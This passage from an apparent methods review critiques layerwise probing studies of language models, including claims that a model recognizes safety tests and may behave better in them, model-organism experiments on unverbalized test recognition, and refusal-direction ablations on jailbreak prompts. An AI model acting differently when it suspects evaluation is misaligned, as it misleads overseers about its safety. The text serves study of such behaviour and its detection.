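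The comparison has to use the largest jump because noise can make one step look unusually large even when the true score rises in a straight line. A straight rise from 0.50 to 0.95 over 32 layers gains about 0.015 per layer. If each score has a standard error of 0.03 and the errors at neighboring layers have a correlation of 0.9, the standard error of a single step is 0.013. The largest of the 31 steps will then typically be about 0.04, nearly three times the average step. Testing that step alone against the average would often give a significant result.

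In the same example, resampling each layer separately would discard the correlation and raise the standard error of a step to 0.042. The largest jump in a gradual curve would then typically be about 0.10, so a real jump of 0.08 would look unremarkable.

Even when a jump is real, its location can be uncertain. Leung's probe for negated sentiment got 11 more of the 64 held-out prompts right at layer 4 than at layer 3, and 9 more right at layer 5 than at layer 4. The changepoint is therefore layer 4, but one fewer correct prompt at layer 4 would have produced a tie. The data support a rapid rise somewhere around layers 4 to 6, but are not enough to identify a single layer. A researcher can express this uncertainty by reporting how often each layer has the largest jump across the resampled curves.

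Rejecting one gradual curve doesn't establish a single abrupt step, because some other smooth curve might fit. It is often more informative to estimate how wide the transition is, for example by fitting

$$S_\ell = a + b\,\sigma\!\left(\frac{\ell - m}{w}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $m$ is the midpoint and $w$ sets the width. The middle 80% of the rise takes about $4.4w$ layers. A $w$ of 0.5 puts it within about two layers, which most readers would call abrupt. A $w$ of 4 spreads it over about 18. If the confidence interval for $w$ includes both values, the study can't say whether the transition was abrupt.

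### Steady changes that look abrupt

The result also depends on the units of the vertical axis. Suppose each class's scores follow a normal distribution with the same spread, and the class means are $\delta$ standard deviations apart. With balanced classes and a threshold halfway between the means,

$$\text{Accuracy} = \Phi(\delta/2), \qquad \text{AUROC} = \Phi(\delta/\sqrt2)$$

with $\Phi$ defined as before. The last column below gives the chance that ten independent readings at this accuracy are all correct, as an exact-match measure would require.

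| Separation $\delta$ | Accuracy | AUROC | Ten readings all correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 69% | 0.76 | 2.5% |
| 2 | 84% | 0.92 | 18% |
| 3 | 93% | 0.98 | 50% |
| 4 | 98% | 1.00 | 79% |

If each layer adds one standard deviation of separation, accuracy rises by 19 points at the first step and by less than 5 at the last, which looks like an early jump followed by a plateau. The exact-match measure rises fastest at the third step, by 32 points. A researcher could place the changepoint at the first or the third layer depending on which measure they chose, even though every layer adds the same separation.

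Converting accuracy back to separation with $\delta = 2\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{Accuracy})$ removes this distortion if the scores are roughly normal. The conversion fails at 100% accuracy, which converts to infinity. A probe that gets 64 out of 64 texts right might have a true accuracy of only about 95%, so separations of 3.4 and 10 could produce the same observed score. A curve that levels off at 1.000 therefore doesn't show that the representation has stopped changing. Testing that would require harder examples.

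Cutoffs add another arbitrary choice. If the separation grows from 0 to 4 in equal steps over 16 layers, AUROC first exceeds 0.9 at layer 8 and accuracy first exceeds 90% at layer 11. A paper that defined emergence as passing 0.9 could report either layer.

Activation vectors often get longer with depth, which directly affects some scores, including the raw dot products behind Palit and colleagues' "belief point". Scale can also affect a refitted logistic regression through the penalty on its weights. If all activations become $c$ times larger, weights that are $c$ times smaller give the same predictions, and their squared length is $c^2$ times smaller. A fixed penalty therefore constrains the probe less at layers with longer vectors, which may explain part of a rise in its score with depth.

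In *Layer-Wise Category Structure in Large Language Models*, Bouwens tested how preprocessing affects the order in which categories become decodable across layers. The study trained 128 layerwise probes on four models, using 215 prompts from 16 task categories. The default analysis standardized the activations. The rank correlation with the default order was only 0.287 when Bouwens used raw activations, and 0.101 when he scaled each prompt's vector to the same length, so the exact order depended mostly on preprocessing. Bouwens makes only broader claims about early, middle and late layers, such as that spatial navigation and logical reasoning become decodable earlier than some other categories. With 16 categories, the study had an 80% chance of detecting agreement between two models only if their true rank correlation was at least about 0.65.

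The choice of token can also change a curve's shape. Haim and McNamee (2026), in *Depth-Wise Emergence of Prediction-Centric Geometry in Large Language Models*, measured how many dimensions a set of activations effectively occupies at each layer of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. At the final full stop of each text, this number rose and fell in the early layers, then stabilized. For tokens a few positions earlier, which differed between texts, the curves were broader and often had several peaks. A transition that appears at one token position might therefore not appear at another, even with the same texts and layers.

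Haim and McNamee describe a "sharp" transition from processing context to forming predictions. Their main evidence comes from 144 prompts about which month comes a given number of months after another. They changed the activations at the starting month or at the last token, and measured how far each change moved the model's answer. Changes at the starting month had more effect in roughly the first two thirds of the layers, and changes at the last token had more effect in the last third.

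This is good evidence that the two parts of the network do different things, but weaker evidence that the change between them is sharp, because two gradual curves also cross at a single point. At the full stops, the distance between two activations became gradually more correlated with the difference in the model's predictions as depth increased. Untrained models had a different pattern of dimensions, which suggests that training produced the pattern in the trained models, but this control doesn't test how abruptly that pattern changes.

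### Zones that cover every layer

One research program claimed an abrupt transition and later withdrew the claim after testing it. In *The Concept Allocation Zone*, Henry (2026) set out to map the depths at which a concept forms rather than search for a single best layer. The study covers seven concepts, including credibility, negation and sentiment, in 35 models with 70 million to 14 billion parameters. A language model wrote 250 contrasting pairs of texts for each concept.

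Henry measures separation at each layer as

$$D_\ell = \frac{\lVert \mu_\ell^{+} - \mu_\ell^{-} \rVert}{\sqrt{\tfrac12\left(\operatorname{tr}\Sigma_\ell^{+} + \operatorname{tr}\Sigma_\ell^{-}\right)}}$$

The numerator is the distance between the two class means. The traces in the denominator add up each class's variance over all activation entries. This measure has no ceiling and needs no classifier, so it avoids some of the problems with accuracy.

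Another problem is that $D_\ell$ divides by the variance in every direction, including directions that don't help tell the classes apart. With 4,096 dimensions, a standard deviation of 1 in each, and class means that are 4 apart, a classifier can reach 98% accuracy, but $D_\ell$ is only $4/64 = 0.06$. If a later layer halves the spread in the 4,095 irrelevant directions, $D_\ell$ nearly doubles, although the best classifier does no better. Two independent samples of 250 texts from the same distribution would also give a $D_\ell$ of about $\sqrt{2/250} = 0.09$, so the null value isn't zero.

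The detector then finds local peaks in the curve of $D_\ell$ and puts a boundary at the lowest point between each pair of neighboring peaks. A peak counts if it stands out from its surroundings by at least 0.5% of the curve's maximum, and a second threshold of 3% merges peaks separated by only a shallow valley. The boundaries divide the whole network into zones, so a curve with one peak gives a single zone containing every layer.

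The detector finds at least one zone for every curve, so finding a zone is no evidence that a concept forms at a particular depth. The number of zones also depends on the threshold. In GPT-2-XL, lowering the threshold from 10% to 0.5% increased the total number of zones for seven concepts from 7 to 10. Henry grades the zones with a score that combines how prominent the peak is, how wide the zone is, and how much of the activations' variance lies along one direction. According to the revised paper, this score does not track how much a zone matters causally.

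### The withdrawn phase transition

When a curve had two main peaks, the difference-of-means directions at those peaks were not very similar. In the revised paper's data, their average cosine ranged from 0.12 to 0.41 across concepts. The first version, from May 2026, also reported that the cosine between neighboring layers dropped at the boundary between zones, to as low as 0.35 in some models. It called the change "abrupt, not gradual" and interpreted it as a phase transition between two ways of encoding the concept.

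If this is right, the direction should turn at the layers where the zones meet. In a follow-up analysis, the match between the turns and the zone boundaries was indistinguishable from a permuted baseline. In the August 2026 revision, Henry withdrew the claim of a phase transition. He now describes the two peaks as candidates for distinct encodings and leaves open whether they are one direction that rotates gradually.

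The original pattern could have looked convincing even if it arose by chance. Suppose a model has 24 layers and one boundary, and the direction turns sharply at three layers chosen at random. At least one turn will fall within one layer of the boundary about 34% of the time, so a researcher who checks dozens of combinations of model and concept will see many such coincidences. To tell whether there are more than chance would produce, the researcher needs a baseline with the same number of turns and boundaries.

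In the companion paper *Geometric Evolution Maps*, Henry (2026) studies the rotation itself in 29 models and 17 concepts. The directions at the first and last layers of a zone had an average cosine of 0.285. Two estimates of the same direction from separate halves of the data had a cosine of about 0.97, so the rotation is much larger than this measure of noise. Henry notes that the comparison is somewhat unfair, because the 0.97 comes from the peak layer, where estimates are most reliable, while the first layer of a zone is noisier. Still, noise alone probably doesn't explain a gap this large.

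A large total rotation can build up gradually. If the direction turned into a new dimension at every layer, with a cosine of 0.95 between neighboring layers, it would have a cosine of 0.29 with its starting point after 24 steps. Henry also reports that the largest turn at any single layer averaged 0.380, on a scale where 0 means no turn and 1 means a right angle. Every trajectory has a largest turn, so this figure needs to be compared with the largest turns in trajectories that rotate gradually. The total rotation also depends on the detector, since wider zones give the direction more layers over which to turn.

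As one measure of stability, Henry computed the cosine between the direction at a zone's last layer and the direction at the next layer, which the paper calls the handoff layer. The average was 0.906. However, the last zone always ends at the model's final layer, which has no next layer, so the measure compares that layer with itself and the cosine is always 1. These cases make up 45.2% of the cosines, and without them the average is 0.828.

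### Is the layer after a zone special?

Henry proposed extracting a concept at the handoff layer, because the concept's direction should have settled by then. To test this, Henry removed the direction at the handoff layers and measured how much separation was left at the end of the network. This left less separation than removing it at the peaks in 341 of 493 cases (69.2%). Since handoff layers are at least as deep as the peaks, Henry also compared them with control layers meant to have the same depth.

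| Comparison | Cases won by the handoff layers |
|---|---|
| The peak layers | 341 of 493 (69.2%) |
| One control layer, matched to the shallowest handoff layer | 361 of 382 (94.5%) |
| One control layer for each handoff layer, at matched depth | 263 of 493 (53.3%) |
| Random windows of layers | 169 of 221 (76.5%) |

The 94.5% came from an uneven comparison. Henry had removed the direction at an average of 2.57 handoff layers but at only one control layer, and most of the handoff layers were deeper than the control. The advantage disappeared once both sides had the same number of layers at similar depths (p = 0.456). Henry concludes that the advantage comes from depth and not from the direction having settled. The comparison with random windows wasn't matched for depth, so its result doesn't count against this conclusion. Even in that comparison, the handoff layers did better in fewer than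 half of the cases in three of the 13 models tested.

Researchers who claim that a certain layer is special should run the same kind of control. A late layer can outperform an early one simply because it is late, so the comparison layers should differ from the layer in question only in the property that is supposed to make it special.

### An order that did not replicate

The first version of *The Concept Allocation Zone* also reported that concepts form in a similar order in different models. Kendall's tau measures this agreement as the share of concept pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so it is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The median tau between each model's order and the average order was 0.473, and tau was positive for all 26 models.

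When Henry repeated the analysis with the current detector and 29 models, the median tau was 0.05, and tau was positive in 17 models (p = 0.54). Seven concepts form 21 pairs, so a tau of 0.05 means 11 pairs are in the same order and 10 in the opposite order. Henry could not fully reconstruct the original method from the published description.

Much of the instability comes from how the analysis locates a concept whose curve has several peaks. The revised analysis uses the zone with the highest composite score, which gives a median tau of 0.05. Using the zone with the tallest peak instead gives 0.43 on the same data. Henry reports both but treats 0.05 as the main result because the composite score is the program's official definition. Individual peaks also moved when Henry rebuilt the dataset. For example, the peak for credibility in GPT-2-XL moved from layer 29 to layer 45 of 48.

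A larger analysis with 17 concepts and 28 models found a median tau of 0.404, which Henry counts as partial support. But that analysis uses the tallest peak, so it doesn't show whether the order would hold under the official definition.

### What remains of the framework

Henry published seven predictions online before running the full analysis, though not in an independent registry. The August revision confirms none of them.

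| Prediction | May 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Removing a direction works best in the middle of a zone | Not supported | Not supported |
| Concepts form in a consistent order across models | Partially supported | Not supported |
| More abstract concepts have wider zones | Exploratory | Exploratory |
| Late decline in separation depends on how the model represents output words | Not testable | Not testable |
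| Zones at similar depths match across models | Supported | Deferred |
| Shallow peaks reflect words and deep peaks reflect their combination | Not supported | Not supported |
| Architecture, not size, determines whether curves have several peaks | Indeterminate | Indeterminate |

Henry still uses the measures and the detector to describe curves, and still finds that separation often has several peaks (2.20 zones per concept and model on average). This finding weakens the case for reporting one best layer, whatever the peaks mean. Henry also maintains that the zones are causally real in a geometric sense. Removing the concept's direction in the lowest-scoring zones reduced separation by more than 20 percentage points in 98% of cases, compared with 28% for layers far from a peak. The ratio between these rates depends heavily on the cutoff, rising from about 1.7 at 5 points to about 20 at 50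 points.

The revised paper concedes that this evidence is partly circular. The distance between the class means defines the zones, and the experiment removes the direction joining those means, then measures the distance again. The distance must fall to zero at the layer where the direction is removed, so only the reduction that persists to the final layer is informative. The experiment also compares layers that Henry selected for high separation with layers selected for low separation, which would produce some difference anyway. The one test that avoids this problem measured the models' next-word predictions, and removing the direction at a peak had no more effect on them than removing it at a matched control layer.

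Henry designed the detector partly in response to early profiles from the same models, so it is not fully independent of the results. A permutation null for the lowest-scoring zones could show how many would appear by chance, but this test was run on only 5 of 28 models, and the result was assumed to hold for the rest. That assumption is risky because noise differs between models. When Henry estimated a direction separately from each half of the data, the two estimates had a cosine of at least 0.966 in seven models but only 0.760 in Gemma-2-2B.

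## Evaluation awareness under format controls

A model that recognizes a safety test could behave better in it than in ordinary use, and the results would then overstate how safe the model is. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness, and it is hard to measure from what a model writes. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, cite a comparison by the UK AI Security Institute. When questioned after an interaction, Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested unprompted in only 2.3% of cases, down from 11.0% for Opus 4.5. Counting only the unprompted mentions would have suggested that awareness had fallen.

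The evidence on behavior is mixed. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, gave harmful requests to 35 models, which complied with 18.0% of them on average. A warning that a grader would assess the response cut this to 13.2%, but a statement that the situation was real cut it further, to 12.2%, so the comparison doesn't show that models behave better in tests specifically.

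A probe could reveal recognition that a model doesn't mention, provided that it detects recognition and not just the typical look of a test.

### Probes on Llama-3.3-70B

In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) computed difference-of-means directions at all 80 layers of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, using six sets of contrasting examples. Their preferred set had 203 questions such as "Are you aware you're undergoing an LLM evaluation?" Each question appeared once with the answer "yes" and once with "no", and they calculated the direction from the difference in activations at the answer.

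Nguyen and colleagues scored the directions on 400 prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset (SAD), half of them test questions and half real user requests. At each set's best layer, AUROC ranged from 0.642 to 0.829. The preferred direction scored 0.816 at layer 23, compared with 0.584 for prompt length, 0.598 for the number of special characters and 0.517 for random directions. They concluded that the probe had learned meaningful features of evaluation awareness. They then applied it to four sets of deception tests, and it classified 37%, 81%, 94% and 100% of the prompts as test-like. If the probe does detect evaluation awareness, the model recognizes many of these prompts as tests.

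Length and special characters were weak baselines, however. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) trained a word-count classifier on the same SAD prompts and got an AUROC of 0.993. The test prompts are multiple-choice questions, so words like "choices" identify them, while "write" and "me" identify user requests. Unlike the preferred probe, the classifier had the advantage of training on SAD's labels, so their scores aren't directly comparable. But a direction that responded only to multiple-choice format could easily reach the probe's 0.816.

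Choosing the best layer also inflates these scores. Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, applied the same method to 11 smaller models. Noël took the example pairs from that study, flipped the sign of each pair's difference at random, and scored the resulting directions on four of the models. At their best layers, these meaningless directions were on average 70% to 116% as far from an AUROC of 0.5 as the published ones. For Qwen2.5-7B, the published distance was 0.190, and the null averaged 0.220 or 0.203 depending on how the prompts were formatted. An AUROC of about 0.7 at the best layer can therefore mean very little. (Sign-flipped directions can be too close to the real one to make a fair null, but here the individual pairs had little in common, with a typical cosine of 0.138 to the full direction.)

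### Crossing format with context

Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, built a dataset that varies a prompt's format separately from its context, meaning whether it comes from a test or from ordinary use:

| | Evaluation | Deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark format | Questions from the benchmarks MMLU, ARC and GSM8K | User messages rewritten as benchmark questions |
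| Casual format | Opening lines from MuTual, a dialogue-reasoning dataset | First messages from ShareGPT, a collection of user conversations |

Devbunova used the language model DeepSeek-V3 to pick out user messages that could plausibly become benchmark questions and rewrite them, for example with four answer options. The model was instructed to preserve the task and not to mention evaluation. The original user messages were much shorter than the benchmark questions (a median of 113 characters against 248), so Devbunova sampled 1,076 of them to match the benchmark questions' lengths.

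The probes were logistic regressions on the last token's activation in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, at ten layers from 8 to 31. Devbunova trained one version on the contrast that earlier studies had used, benchmark questions against casual user messages, and a "paired" version on all four groups. These are the shares of prompts that each version classified as evaluation at layer 24:

| Prompts | Intended label | Single-contrast probe | Paired probe |
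|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | Evaluation | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Dialogue openings | Evaluation | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| User messages | Deployment | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Rewritten user messages | Deployment | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The single-contrast probe follows the format in every row. To test whether it was responding to formal language instead, Devbunova had user messages rewritten in an academic tone without changing their structure. The probe classified almost none of these as evaluation, but it classified 88% to 91% of messages that were both formal and in benchmark format as evaluation, so it responds to the template and hardly at all to the tone. Some early rewrites accidentally included answers, which hid part of the effect. Removing the answers raised the error rate on rewritten messages from 55–70% to about 94%.

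Devbunova concludes that probes trained on a single contrast largely track benchmark structure. The study tests linear probing as a method on one model, and Devbunova explicitly leaves open whether models represent being tested.

The labels record where a prompt came from, which isn't always what a model should infer from it. Users rarely write four-option questions, so a model that recognized tests might reasonably take messages rewritten in that format for tests. The opening line of a dialogue gives a model little reason to suspect a test. The table therefore isn't evidence that models don't recognize tests.

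The paired probe's success also gives less support than it seems to Devbunova's interpretation that the probe learned context once format no longer predicted the label. Each of the four groups has its own source or rewriting process and only one label, so a probe could instead learn to recognize MuTual's lines, which are shorter than the other prompts, and DeepSeek's phrasing. Testing on a new source would have ruled this out. Both probes failed the closest thing to such a test, classifying none of 920 prompts from the safety benchmarks AdvBench and HarmBench as evaluation.

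Nayan and colleagues used this crossed dataset to test the kind of probes Nguyen and colleagues had used, in ten Gemma models. The best layers had AUROCs of 0.631 to 0.752, while the averages across layers were between 0.46 and 0.60. Some separation remains, but it is about as much as Noël's meaningless directions achieved on SAD in other models.

Nayan and colleagues nevertheless describe the representation as format-invariant. Their main evidence is that a logistic regression probe trained on the original SAD prompts kept an AUROC of at least 0.98 on rewritten prompts, even though the rewrites lowered Gemma-2-9B-Instruct's own accuracy at identifying tests from 57.5% to as little as 33.8%. However, the rewrites add the same text to every prompt, such as an instruction to answer in JSON, and leave the multiple-choice questions in multiple-choice form. A probe that detected only format would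 therefore also perform well on the rewritten prompts.

### Matched pairs and mismatched tests

The direction that Heidari and colleagues used in August 2026 to separate MASK from WildChat seems to avoid this problem. The two prompts in each of their 16 pairs match in style and content and differ only in whether they address a user or an evaluator.

The two test sets still look very different. MASK prompts often give the model a role and instructions, such as to act as a supermarket manager and blame a closure on safety concerns. The WildChat prompts are ordinary user requests, and the sample excludes conversations with system messages. Heidari and colleagues acknowledge that the sets differ in topic, style and length, but argue that surface features are unlikely to dominate a direction fitted on matched pairs.

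That answers only half of the objection. The difference between the two sets' average scores is

$$\hat v_\ell^\top\big(\mu_\ell^{\text{MASK}}-\mu_\ell^{\text{WildChat}}\big)=\hat v_\ell^\top\Delta_{\text{context}}+\hat v_\ell^\top\Delta_{\text{format}}+\hat v_\ell^\top\Delta_{\text{other}}$$

Here $\hat v_\ell$ is the fitted direction, and the three $\Delta$ terms are the parts of the difference in activations that come from being a test, from format, and from everything else. Matching the pairs keeps format from influencing the fit, but it doesn't make $\hat v_\ell$ perpendicular to $\Delta_{\text{format}}$. If format shifts the activations by 10 standard deviations and the direction has a cosine of only 0.1 with that shift, the scores will differ by one standard deviation, which gives an AUROC of 0.76 even if context contributes nothing. A model may well associate evaluators with exam-like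 text, which could produce such an overlap.

The transfer results across datasets give some reason to suspect this. Heidari and colleagues set a threshold to separate GSM8K and TruthfulQA from WildChat, then applied it to MASK. For Nemotron3-49B, with scores averaged over all tokens, accuracy in the middle and late layers fell below chance because the relationship that held for the first two benchmarks reversed on MASK. A direction that measured whether the model was being tested should put all three benchmarks on the same side of WildChat. AUROC also fell below 0.5 at several layers in other models, especially the Olmo models.

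Results can still depend on the wording of the prompts even when the pairs are perfectly matched. Noël wrapped identical tasks in six evaluation framings and six deployment framings, and computed a direction for each of the 36 combinations in ten models. Directions from the same combination but different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, while those from different combinations averaged 0.37. In the four Qwen2.5 models, the correlation between a probe's score and model size ranged from −0.99 to +0.94 depending on the combination, so a researcher who tried only one could have reported either that evaluation awareness rises with scale or that it falls.

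Steering doesn't show what the direction detects either. When Heidari and colleagues pushed activations toward the evaluation side, a judge's rating of how clearly the model showed awareness of being tested rose by 0.2 to 1.5 points at its peak, on a 0-to-3 scale. Steering along the direction can evidently make a model talk about tests, but the direction could still separate MASK from WildChat by their format.

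### The same direction within one dataset

A better test compares prompts from the same dataset, which requires knowing which ones the model took for tests. Donnelly and colleagues created these labels by fine-tuning Qwen3.5-27B to put a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it recognized a test, and to avoid discussing tests in its reasoning. They then computed the direction from the same 16 pairs in the original model and used it, just before the fine-tuned model began to reason, to predict whether the sign would appear in its answer.

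| Dataset | AUROC of the 16-pair direction |
|---|---|
| WildChat | 0.477 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.494 |
| Triggers | 0.443 |
| BBH | 0.931 |

The first word of the prompt explains the one high score, on BBH. Every BBH prompt begins with either "Answer" or "Make", and that word alone predicts the sign with an AUROC of 0.973. Without such a cue, the direction did no better than chance. The best of the study's ten probes was trained on reasoning in which the original model had mentioned tests. It reached 0.794 on WildChat but was also near chance on EvalAwareBench and Triggers.

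The sign is an imperfect label of evaluation awareness. It appeared in 99.7% of answers to MMLU questions but only 5.0% of answers to HarmBench prompts, so it largely follows exam format. But telling the model that it was not being evaluated cut the rate to below 1% on every dataset where the researchers tried this, including MMLU, so format isn't the only factor.

Fine-tuning might also have changed how the model represents tests, which would make a direction from the original model less useful. But steering the fine-tuned model along that direction at six layers still raised the rate of the sign on HarmBench from 5.0% to 40.8%, and steering the other way lowered it to 0.2%. The direction can therefore influence whether the model signals a test, though it doesn't predict which prompts will make the model do so.

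### Decoding, gain and depth

Linear probes can separate benchmark prompts from user requests in every model these studies tested. This does not show that the probes can decode the model's own recognition of a test, and the within-dataset results on that question are mostly negative.

It has not been shown that the direction separates prompts better than surface form does. Text alone is nearly enough to solve SAD, and differences in format could explain why MASK separates from WildChat. A fair baseline for a transferred direction would be a direction computed from the same 16 pairs, using input embeddings averaged over each prompt.

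The claimed depth profiles are not stable across resampled test items or between studies. Manek reports that the best layer moves from late to early as models grow. In Qwen2.5, it is 97% of the way through the 3B model and 3% of the way through the 32B model. When Noël resampled the test items, the best layer typically varied over 26% of the network's depth, and over 83% in one case. Manek places the best layer for Gemma 2 9B at 98% depth, but Nayan and colleagues, using a similar method and a subset of the same test data, place it at layer 4 of 41.

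The peak also depends on the dataset. Of the ten Gemma models that Nayan and colleagues scored on both SAD and Devbunova's crossed prompts, four had best layers at least 20 layers apart:

| Model | Best layer on SAD | Best layer on crossed prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, base | 32 | 2 |
| Gemma 3 4B, instruction-tuned | 13 | 33 |
| Gemma 3 12B, base | 46 | 2 |
| Gemma 3 12B, instruction-tuned | 16 | 47 |

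Devbunova's single-contrast probes show no emergence over the layers tested. Their error rate on rewritten user messages was between 94.3% and 94.6% at every layer reported from 8 to 31, so whatever they detect was already available by layer 8.

### The experiment that would decide it

The deciding experiment would combine Devbunova's crossed formats with Donnelly and colleagues' labels for individual prompts. Researchers would write each task both as a benchmark question and as a casual request. To each version they would add either a detail that reveals a test, such as obviously fake customer records, or one that doesn't, such as realistic records. They would train a model to signal when it recognizes a test, using data where format doesn't predict the correct signal. They would fit the 16-pair direction both before and after this training, in case the training changes the representation.

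The main measurement would be how well the direction predicts the model's signal within each format, on new tasks and new kinds of giveaway. An AUROC near 0.5 in both formats would suggest that the direction separated MASK from WildChat by something other than recognition. A high AUROC in both formats, above that of a text classifier trained on the same signals, would be good evidence that the probe detects recognition. Repeating the measurement at every layer with resampled prompts would show whether the peak's location is stable enough to report.

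## How often claims about truth, deception and harm survive

No one appears to have published a systematic census of layerwise probing claims. *Position* (2026) comes closest, with an audit of whether ten interpretability papers disclose the assumptions behind their causal claims. Only two of the ten are about probing, and the audit is not about null baselines.

The claims in this section come from keyword searches for papers that probe language models layer by layer for truth, deception, harm, refusal, sycophancy or awareness of being tested. Most of the papers are preprints from 2025 and 2026. Some were included because they ran an unusual control and others because someone had already re-examined them, so the sample is not random, and controls are probably more common in it than in the literature as a whole.

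### The audit rule

The audit asks four questions about each claim:

- Does the probe beat random labels or random directions?
- Does it beat the input text?
- Does it beat a model without the relevant training?
- Did anyone test the claimed location or abruptness of the change?

A claim survives a question if it clearly beats every reported null of that kind, including those from later studies. It fails if one of those nulls comes close. The answer is "unclear" if the evidence could go either way, and a dash means no such test turned up. A dash does not count as a failure, since the claim might pass easily if someone ran the control.

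*Beyond Correctness* (2026) applied a similar scheme to 25 published comparisons in another field, machine learning on tables. For one type of claim, 1 control supported the claim, 11 did not, and 6 were indeterminate because the published descriptions left out necessary details. The paper gives two caveats that also apply here: such counts do not estimate how common the problem is in the wider literature, and a claim with an inadequate control may still be true.

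Researchers sometimes give a reason for leaving out a control. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), which probes models for the number of characters in a word, argues that control tasks are unsuitable for its experiments because the concern that a probe memorizes a label for each word doesn't apply. It adds that its probe, a single linear layer, has little capacity to memorize. The first argument is reasonable if the probe wasn't trained on the test words. The second is weaker, since Hewitt and Liang's linear probe got 71% of its random labels right.

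### Self-harm in the last layers

*Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models* (Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros, 2026) reports that information about self-harm "crystallizes" in the final 3 to 7% of a network's layers. The researchers trained a logistic regression probe at every layer of four models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, using the last token of social media posts. One dataset had 200 posts about self-harm and 200 with no sensitive content. The other had 600 posts, half of them about self-harm. The models' best AUROCs ranged from 0.70 to 0.82 on the first dataset and from 0.92 to 0.97 on the second.

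The probe did best at the last layer in six of the eight combinations of model and dataset, and at the second-to-last layer in the other two. The depth range of 93 to 97% seems to come from counting layers from zero, which makes the last layer of a 16-layer model number 15 (94%) and that of a 34-layer model number 33 (97%). A score that climbed slowly through every layer would also be highest at the end, so these results are weak evidence that anything forms in the last layers.

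For Llama 3.2 3B on the larger dataset, the same paper also measures the gap between the two classes along the difference-of-means direction, in standard deviations. The gap was largest at layer 14 of 28 (2.20) and slightly smaller at layer 27 (2.08), where the probe did best. The paper suggests that directions in the middle of the network are strong but not yet sufficient for accurate classification. The length of the activation vectors may partly explain why the two peaks differ, because the paper doesn't normalize the activations and uses the same penalty at every layer. *Telling FIBS* (2026), which trains probes to detect sabotage, reduces this problem by dividing each layer's activations by their typical length.

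Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros report no null baseline. A shuffled-label baseline would probably not change their conclusion, since an AUROC of 0.70 on 400 balanced posts is about seven standard deviations above chance. A text classifier baseline could change it substantially, because the probe's false positives on the first dataset were mostly mental health advocacy, posts with content warnings and descriptions of other people's crises, all of which share vocabulary with posts about self-harm.

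However, a fair text baseline might need more than 400 posts. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* reports that TF-IDF's AUROC for toxicity was 0.904 with about 5,000 labeled examples but 0.836 with 500.

### Harmful intent that grows with depth

In *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026) used linear discriminant analysis (which adjusts the difference of means for variation within each class) to fit a direction for harm at each layer of four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They then took the cosine between this direction and each prompt's last-token activation. They report that the average cosine rose steadily over layers 8 to 32 for harmful prompts and stayed near zero for harmless ones.

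They also built a detector that summarizes each prompt's curve in seven numbers, such as its total rise and the first layer where it passes a threshold. The detector's average F1 score across eight benchmarks was between 84.7 and 89.3, depending on the model.

In the three models tested with random directions in place of the fitted ones, the detector's F1 score fell by about 9 points, to between 77 and 80. The claim survives this control, since the fitted directions do better. But guessing gives an F1 of about 50 on balanced data, so random directions still achieve roughly three quarters of the detector's improvement over guessing. Harmful and harmless prompts in these benchmarks evidently differ in many directions, and a classifier that combines all the layers can use these differences.

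It is unclear whether the detector does better than classifying from the text alone. The paper describes one of its baselines as a classifier on the embedding layer in one place and on the last layer in another. If the first description is right, the detector beats a classifier on the input embeddings by 4 to 7 points, but if the second is right, there is no embedding baseline. Llama Guard 3, a separate language model that is given only the prompt's text, averaged 87.8, which is better than the detector did with three of the four models. It was trained on different data, though, so the scores aren't directly comparable.

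The results by category also fit poorly with the paper's explanation that the curve is especially good at detecting jailbreaks because these prompts conceal their intent and reveal it gradually. In Llama-3.1-8B, jailbreaks passed the threshold at layer 7.4 on average, while direct harmful requests passed it at layer 14.2. If the curve tracked the gradual detection of hidden intent, direct requests should pass first. The early signal for jailbreaks would make more sense if the direction responded to their style, such as elaborate role-play.

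Mohammad and Bayazıt support the steady rise with a formal proposition, but one of its assumptions is that harmful prompts' scores rise with depth. When a reviewer objected that this nearly restated the observation, they replied that they intended the proposition as a "conditional grounding", not a derivation. They did not compare the steady rise with other shapes or report results for an untrained model.

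Their best evidence about depth is an intervention on 200 jailbreak prompts. Removing the harm direction at the layer with the steepest rise lowered Llama's refusal rate from 94.5% to 61.0%. Removing it at layer 4 lowered the rate only to 89.0%, and removing it at layer 30 only to 88.0%. This suggests that the direction matters most in the middle of the network. The result would have been more convincing with a control that removed a random direction at the same layers.

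### Ambition with random labels and random inputs

In *What are They Thinking?*, Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026) probed seven models for the abstract concepts of ambition, investigation, democracy and envy. They took sentences from old books as templates and had GPT-4o write two versions of each, one with the concept and one without. In one pair for ambition, a character aims to reach a million followers in the version with the concept and needs the followers to see something in the version without it. They then had GPT-4o relabel every example with a second prompt and kept only pairs with opposite labels, which left 11,854 examples for ambition.

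In Llama-3-8B, a probe on the average of the input embeddings had an accuracy of 87%. A probe on the last token had an accuracy of about 50% at the embeddings, 81% at layer 1, 91% at layer 15 and 92% at layer 32. This rise looks like a concept emerging, but the last-token probe was about 5 points more accurate than the averaged-embedding probe at its best layer and less accurate at layer 1.

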